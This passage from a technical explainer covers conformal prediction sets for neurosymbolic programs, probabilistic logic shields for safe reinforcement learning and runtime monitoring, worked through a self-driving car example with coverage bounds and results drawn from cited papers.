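After the third method narrows the conclusions, the fact set may still contain lists that lead to an excluded conclusion. In the X-ray test, almost half the lists did. COCOCO, the method Bortolotti and colleagues introduce, also removes these lists.

It starts with a fact set $\Gamma$ and a separately calibrated conclusion set $\Upsilon$. It keeps a conclusion only if some list in $\Gamma$ leads to it, and a list only if its conclusion is in $\Upsilon$:

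$$\Upsilon' = \Upsilon \cap r(\Gamma), \qquad \Gamma' = \{\, c \in \Gamma : r(c) \in \Upsilon \,\}$$

For the two digits, $\Gamma$ contains (3, 5) and (8, 5). If direct calibration gives the sums {8, 9}, the revision removes 9 because neither pair adds up to it, and removes (8, 5) because its sum, 13, is not in the set. This leaves the sum 8 and the pair (3, 5). If direct calibration gives only {9}, both revised sets are empty. If the rules are sound, at least one of the original sets must then have missed the true value.

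Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one revision is enough. Every surviving list leads to a surviving conclusion, and every surviving conclusion follows from a surviving list, so a second pass would remove nothing. They also prove that the result is the largest pair of subsets that are consistent with each other, so the revision removes nothing it could have kept.

The revision can lose the true facts in two ways. The fact set may not have contained them, or the conclusion set may have missed the true conclusion, in which case the revision deletes the true facts too. If the rules are sound, both revised sets therefore have a coverage of at least

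$$1 - \varepsilon_F - \varepsilon_C$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the error level of the conclusion set. Two levels of 10% guarantee 80%. An engineer who needs 90% after the revision has to start with 5% for each.

The table shows DeepProbLog's results with both levels at 10%. "Before" refers to the fact sets that the third method above leaves unchanged.

| Task | Possible fact lists | Lists in the set, before → after | Fact coverage, before → after | Conclusion coverage |
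|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.30 → 2.90 | 91% → 83% | 88% |
| Photographs (RIVAL-10) | 128 | 6.33 → 5.85 | 92% → 84% | 89% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.06 → 53.49 | 90% → 83% | 87% |
| Digit pairs (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 100 | 100 → 12.13 | 100% → 90% | 90% |

The revision removed almost half of the lists for the X-rays, but it lowered fact coverage by 7 to 10 percentage points on all four tasks. The revised sets were still far more reliable than DeepProbLog's single best guess, which got all four X-ray findings right in 47% of cases.

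The largest reduction, from 100 pairs to 12.13, is little evidence of the network's ability to read digits. MNIST-EvenOdd is a benchmark for reasoning shortcuts, and the network had learned from the sums alone. Its readings were so unreliable that the fact sets had to include every possible pair to reach their coverage target, so the revised sets contain all the pairs that add up to one of the remaining sums. There are nine such pairs for a sum of 10 and seven each for 6 and 12, and the sets contained 1.55 sums on average, which accounts for the average of about 12 pairs. The unrevised sets are more informative about the shortcut, because a set that includes every digit shows that the network's symbol for that image can't be trusted.

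### When the rules are incomplete

If the rules are not sound, the true facts may not lead to the true conclusion. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the true conclusion follows from some list in the fact set, given that the set contains the true list. The conclusions derived from the facts then have a coverage of at least $(1-\varepsilon_F)\,\delta$, and the revised conclusions have at least

$$(1-\varepsilon_F)\,\delta - \varepsilon_C$$

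The RIVAL-10 photographs show ten classes of animals and vehicles, which the program identifies by seven attributes such as wheels, wings and hair. Its rules cannot distinguish cars from trucks or dogs from horses. Bortolotti and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.8, since the program can pick the right class for only eight of the ten. With both error levels at 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

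The paper compares this bound with a coverage of 0.80, but that is the coverage of plain DeepProbLog, which returns a single class. The revised sets reached 0.89.

The gap between 0.62 and 0.89 probably arises because a $\delta$ of 0.8 applies only if the program returns just one of two tied classes. If one class in each tied pair could never be derived and all ten classes were equally common, the revised sets could cover at most 80% of the photographs. The paper's definitions let the program return both tied classes, and the coverage of 0.89 suggests that it did. The true class then always follows from the true attributes, so $\delta$ is 1 and the guarantee rises to 0.80.

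Rules that omit a hazard are more dangerous than rules with ties. The driving program has no rule for cyclists, so when one crosses an otherwise empty road, it derives only `may_go` from the true facts. Even if direct calibration gives {`may_go`, `must_stop`}, the revision removes the correct conclusion, `must_stop`. The directly calibrated set keeps its 90% guarantee whatever the rules are, so an engineer who doubts the rules should not revise it.

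### Choosing the size of the sets

Ordinary conformal prediction fixes the error level and accepts whatever set size results. A doctor may prefer to fix the size, for example at no more than five combinations of findings. A variant of COCOCO supports this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity with a mean of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches $1/\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The variant divides a candidate's score by the average of that score and all the calibration scores:

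$$E = \frac{(n+1)\,s(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + s(x,y)}$$

For the true label, this is an e-value. With an error level of 10%, the set keeps every candidate whose $E$ is below 10.

The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the variant can average over the facts instead of dividing the error level among them. However, a single implausible fact has less effect when there are more facts to average. With 20 facts and an error level of 10%, one fact needs an $E$ of 200 to exclude a list by itself if the others contribute almost nothing.

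E-values also allow the engineer to choose the error level after seeing the data, and the guarantee then uses the expected level. On the X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues limited the average set size to two severity levels and five combinations of findings, so individual sets can be larger. The revised sets contained 1.80 severity levels and 3.57 combinations on average, with coverages of 0.91 and 0.89. They compare these coverages with targets of 0.82 and 0.77, which are the guarantees before revision. Their theorem requires adding the two error levels, so the guarantee after revision is only 1 − 0.18 − 0.23 = 0.59.

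### Coverage is an average

A coverage of 99% means that the sets miss the truth in at most 1% of all cases, but these misses may be concentrated in the cases that matter. Suppose the car acts only when the set contains a single conclusion, which happens in 20% of frames. All the misses could fall within those frames, so

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{act}) \le \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{act})} = \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.05$$

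Up to 5% of the actions can be wrong, five times the nominal level. To guarantee 1% for the actions in this way, the engineer would need an error level of 0.2%.

Rare hazards raise the same problem, because a system that never detects pedestrians still has 99% coverage if they appear in only 1% of frames. Angelopoulos and Bates list extensions that calibrate each group of inputs or each label separately. For the car, this means setting the threshold for "true" using only frames with a pedestrian. The set then includes "true" in at least 99% of such frames, so the miss rate is at most 1%. This requires at least 99 labelled frames with pedestrians, and more for each further group, such as pedestrians at night. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that coverage for each individual input is impossible to guarantee in general.

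### New conditions and missing labels

The guarantee also requires the test data to be like the calibration data. The examples must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Frames from one drive in sunshine are not exchangeable with frames from a foggy night. Neighbouring frames of a video also resemble each other, so a thousand frames from one drive contain much less information than a thousand from different drives. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) points out that even small adversarial changes to the inputs can break exchangeability and reduce coverage. It proposes a conformal method with a reasoning component that is designed to be certifiably robust to such changes.

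Engineers can correct for some shifts. In the earlier example, the share of frames with pedestrians rises from 5% to 20% near the school. Frames with pedestrians are therefore 0.20/0.05 = 4 times as common there as in the calibration data, and other frames are 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 times as common. The Pennsylvania lecture uses such ratios to draw a new calibration sample. The engineer keeps every frame with pedestrians and keeps each other frame with a probability of 0.84/4 = 0.21. Of 10,000 frames, about 2,500 remain, and a fifth of those have pedestrians.

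If only the frequency of pedestrians has changed, the engineer can estimate these ratios without labelling frames near the school. Suppose the network detects 99% of pedestrians, gives false alarms in 1% of other frames, and reports pedestrians in 22% of the new frames. The true share is then (0.22 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 21%. The lecture turns such estimates into intervals and uses the most cautious ratios within them. When the appearance of the scenes has changed, the lecture offers only heuristics.

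Finally, the sets for facts require labelled facts, even if the network learned only from final answers. The labels for different facts can come from different images, so no dashcam frame needs labels for all 21 of its facts. But 21 yes-or-no facts allow about two million lists, and Bortolotti and colleagues say this kind of task is a bottleneck for their method. On the smaller tasks they tested, COCOCO took at most 1.5 times as long as the plain system.

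## Using the bounds to decide when to act

To act on a bound, the car needs a rule that weighs the risk against the costs of both mistakes. Suppose wrongly going costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, and let $r$ be the probability that the car ought to stop. Going then costs $1000r$ on average and stopping costs $1-r$, so going is cheaper only if

$$1000\,r < 1-r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < \tfrac{1}{1001} \approx 0.001$$

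In the example frame, $r$ is 0.0494. Going has an expected loss of 49.4 and stopping 0.95, so the car should stop, even though `may_go` has a probability of 95%. If a wrong "go" at walking pace is only 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold rises to about 0.01, and the car should still stop.

### Three inputs to the rule

The car's decision can depend on whether it applies this rule to a single probability, applies it to the upper end of a range, or acts on a prediction set instead. Suppose that in a clear frame the network gives `red_light` a probability of 0.0002 and `pedestrian` 0.0003. The risk is then 0.0005, so the car goes. If labelled frames show only that the two probabilities are at most 0.0005 and 0.002, the risk could be as high as 0.0025, so the car stops. A prediction set with an error level of 1% might contain only `may_go`, in which case the car would go.

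| Input | The car goes if | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | The risk is below 0.001 | Lowest average cost | The query probability is calibrated |
| Range | The upper end of the risk is below 0.001 | Risk below 0.001 | The range contains the true risk |
| Prediction set | The set contains only `may_go` | A wrong "go" in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all frames | New frames resemble the calibration frames |

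The rule for prediction sets is a max-min rule, which picks the action with the best worst case over the set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that using this rule with well-designed sets is optimal for a risk-averse agent. Here, a risk-averse agent is one that wants a good result with a chosen probability, such as 99%, however bad the other 1% of results are. But if the car wrongly goes in 1% of frames, the average loss is 10 per frame, at least ten times the loss from always stopping.

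*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that prediction sets, unlike probabilities, don't estimate the risk numerically. The engineer therefore has to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be when choosing the error level. If the car goes in half of all frames, an error level of 0.05% ensures that at most 0.1% of the decisions to go are wrong. An error level this low requires at least 1,999 calibration frames.

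### Reweighting actions by their safety

In many systems a separate neural network chooses the action, and the logic program only supervises it. The network's policy gives each action a probability, learned by trying actions and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning). A shield is a component that changes the policy's choices to make them safer.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, built a shield from a ProbLog program with neural predicates. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, the program computes the probability that the action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ by this value and rescales the results to add up to 1:

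$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s), \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

In the example frame, going is safe with probability 0.9506. Suppose that stopping is always safe and that the policy goes with probability 0.9. Then

$$P_\pi(\text{safe}) = 0.9 \times 0.9506 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9555$$
$$\pi^+(\text{go}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9506}{0.9555} = 0.895$$

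The shielded car still goes with probability 0.895, so the chance of an unsafe step falls only from 0.9 × 0.0494 = 0.0445 to 0.895 × 0.0494 = 0.0442. Under the cost rule, the car would never go here.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes a policy less safe, according to the program's own probabilities. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety under the policy divided by the mean of that safety, so it is large only when the actions differ widely in safety. In one of their examples, an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8 and accelerating into it causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. If a policy accelerates half the time and otherwise brakes safely, the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.22. But if the policy always accelerates, the shield changes nothing, because rescaling the action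 probabilities to sum to 1 brings the probability of accelerating back to 1.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) state that probabilistic logic shields guarantee greater safety than the original policy in expectation, but not safety at each step.

### Forbidding actions above a threshold

A threshold shield removes every action whose risk exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.001, it removes "go" in the example frame and the car stops. The program's computed chance of an unsafe step falls from 0.0445 to 0.

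*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes a shield that instead compares each action with the safest one available. This always leaves at least one action, though it may be very dangerous, whereas a fixed limit can rule out every action. If a car is already on a railway crossing, both stopping and going may exceed a limit of 0.001. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call such situations stuck states and suggest that the system could abort or hand control to a person. When no action meets the limit, the method in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks the action closest to it, which avoids getting stuck but gives up the bound in that state.

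The shield of Scarbro and colleagues allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the prediction set. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates perception's confusion matrix from labelled data, with a confidence interval for each entry. Its shield tracks every probability distribution over states that fits these intervals, and allows an action only if the action's lowest probability of being acceptable across those distributions passes a threshold.

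The shields were tested on a simulated aircraft that had to follow a centreline for 20 steps. The table gives the results of 200 runs with each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures. The two comparisons use different perception data.

| Comparison | Input to the shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| First | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
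| Second | Ranges | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Second | Prediction sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

Prediction sets prevented more failures than ranges, but mainly by blocking nearly every run. If the penalty is 1,000 for a failure and 1 for getting stuck, the average penalty per run is about 126 with prediction sets and about 320 with ranges. Refusing to start would reduce it to 1, so at these stakes it is better not to act when perception is this poor.

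### The 2023 experiments with imperfect sensors

Yang and colleagues tested their reweighting shield in three simple games. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires, while in Pacman the fires move. In Car Racing, a car has to stay off the grass. They used two versions of each game and trained every agent five times, for 600,000 steps each time. The imperfect sensors were neural networks with more than 99% accuracy on 100 validation images.

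The comparison included an agent without a shield and one whose shield rounded each sensor reading to true or false and rejected unsafe actions. With imperfect sensors, the paper reports 51.3% fewer violations than without a shield and 24.5% fewer than with the rejecting shield. Averages of the paper's detailed results, on a scale from 0 to 1 for each game, imply larger reductions of 58% and 41%:

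| Agent | Violations, perfect sensors | Violations, imperfect sensors |
|---|---|---|
| No shield (uses no safety sensors) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Rejecting shield | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Reweighting shield | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reweighting shield and training penalty | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The last row reports the full method, which also penalises unsafe policies during training. This penalty accounts for much of the advantage over the rejecting shield. Violations were about as common with perfect sensors as with imperfect ones, so the experiment shows little about how well the shields work when perception is poor.

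The rejecting shield failed for another reason. In one version of Car Racing, it led to more violations than using no shield, even with perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors detect grass but not the car's inertia. Inertia is therefore a missing fact, like the cyclist in the driving program.

### Longer sequences of actions

A shield that looks only one step ahead can let a car drive into a situation where it can no longer stop. In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57. But the circuit's size grew from 116 to 8,246, and with four steps a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

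Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extended the method to options, which are sequences of actions such as driving to the next intersection. They define the safety of an option $o$ as

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\Bigr]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the average covers the ways the option might unfold. If each of 20 steps is safe with probability 0.999, the option is safe with probability 0.98. The product assumes that the steps' safety outcomes are independent, given the states and actions. A second network learns to estimate this value from experience, so nobody has to model the future in the logic program. The shield then reweights options with the same formula as before.

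They tested this in a simulated city where pedestrians stood on the shortest route to the goal in half of the episodes on average. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its last move, so braking late could fail. Over ten training runs of 500,000 steps each, the option shield had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield if the second network was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer if that network learned during the runs. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

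Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so their results show the value of looking ahead but not what happens when perception is wrong.

### How risk accumulates

Small risks add up over many decisions. If each of $n$ independent decisions is wrong with probability $r$, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1-r)^n, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A car that decides 30 times a second makes 1,000 decisions in 33 seconds. The cost rule still gives the lowest average cost if costs add across decisions, but it does not ensure that a whole trip is safe. To keep the chance of an error over 1,000 decisions below 1%, each decision's risk has to be about 0.00001.

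Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a threshold shield. If perception is perfect, the system starts in a safe state and it never gets stuck, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, where $\lambda$ is the risk limit for each action. For imperfect perception, Scarbro and Mangal guarantee safety over $H$ steps with a probability of at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\beta$ is the required probability that an action is acceptable and $\gamma$ is the probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe. The guarantee holds at the confidence level of the intervals. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, the guaranteed probability of safety over 20 steps is 36%, and raising it to 99% requires $\beta = 0.9995$.

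One way to limit the total is to give each trip a risk budget. If the budget is 0.01, the car can make ten decisions with a risk of 0.001 each, and after that it may take only actions with negligible risk. This bounds the trip's risk without assuming independence, if each figure is a valid upper bound given everything that happened before that decision.

Such a budget also blocks some acceptable behaviour. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that some of this blocking is unavoidable. Suppose a car reaches one of two junctions with equal probability, and each junction offers an action that always causes a crash. If the permitted total risk is 0.5, a policy that crashes only at the left junction meets the limit, and so does one that crashes only at the right. But a shield that allows both policies also allows one that crashes at both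 junctions, with a total risk of 1. So no shield can enforce the limit and still allow every policy that meets it.

### When errors persist from frame to frame

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so their errors often occur together. If each of 1,000 decisions has a 0.1% risk of error, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the errors are related. If errors always come in runs of 20 frames, the average is still one wrong frame per 1,000, but the chance of any error in 1,000 frames is only about 5%.

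Fewer incidents do not make the car safer if each one lasts longer. After a single wrong frame, the car can correct itself in the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which software loses track of a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the probability of missing 14 given frames in a row is $0.1^{14}$. If it still misses 10% of frames but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.9^{13}$, or about 2.5%.

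In simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. An engineer should therefore measure how long misses last and count errors per crossing as well as per frame. *The missing link* (2021) bases its safety argument on patterns of errors across frames, for example drives in which the detector misses objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

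### What to monitor in use

A guarantee holds only while its conditions do, so the operator has to keep checking them. For the driving program, the plan could be:

| Condition | Check | Event that withdraws the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Stated roads, weather and sensors | Log location, visibility and lens condition | The car leaves these conditions |
| Accurate facts | Label random frames, including some with no reported hazard | A miss rate exceeds its limit |
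| Calibrated `may_go` | Compare stated risks with observed errors | Errors clearly exceed the stated risks |
| Tested network and rules | Log the version of each | Someone installs an untested update |

The log should also contain each frame's fact probabilities, the resulting bound, the threshold and the action. To check for drift in calibration, the engineer randomly samples frames in which the car went, adds up their stated risks, and compares the sum with the number of errors people find. If the sum over 10,000 frames is 4 but people find 12 errors, the stated risks are almost certainly too low. If they were correct and errors were independent, the probability of 12 or more errors would be below 0.1%.

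Repeating an ordinary statistical test every week would eventually raise a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead uses testing by betting, which controls false alarms over the whole period. In a simple version, the monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the error rate is above 0.001. After each labelled frame, it multiplies the capital by

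$$1 + 9\,(e - 0.001)$$

where $e$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An error multiplies the capital by almost 10, and a correct frame reduces it by 0.9%. If the true rate never exceeds 0.001, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can use 20 as the alarm level. Two errors in the first 100 frames bring it to about 41 and withdraw the guarantee.

Monitors that need no labels can respond sooner but are less reliable. *TRIM* (2026) uses a network's internal activity to predict errors in 3D object detection. Its best version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half the errors, and 76% when set to catch 95%. A car that stopped at every alarm would stop too often to be practical, so these monitors can help choose frames to label but cannot replace random spot checks.

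Acting on the bounds also changes the data the system encounters. Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration images without a shield and leave open whether the coverage guarantee still holds with one, since a shielded system visits different states. Similarly, a car that stops more often records more frames from the edge of a crossing, so the engineer needs new labelled frames from drives that use the final decision rule.

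The operator should define the fallback and the events that require withdrawing the guarantee before the car goes into service. Once the guarantee is withdrawn, the car can no longer use `may_go` as permission to drive. It might hand control to a person or stop in a safe place until engineers have found the cause and retested the system.
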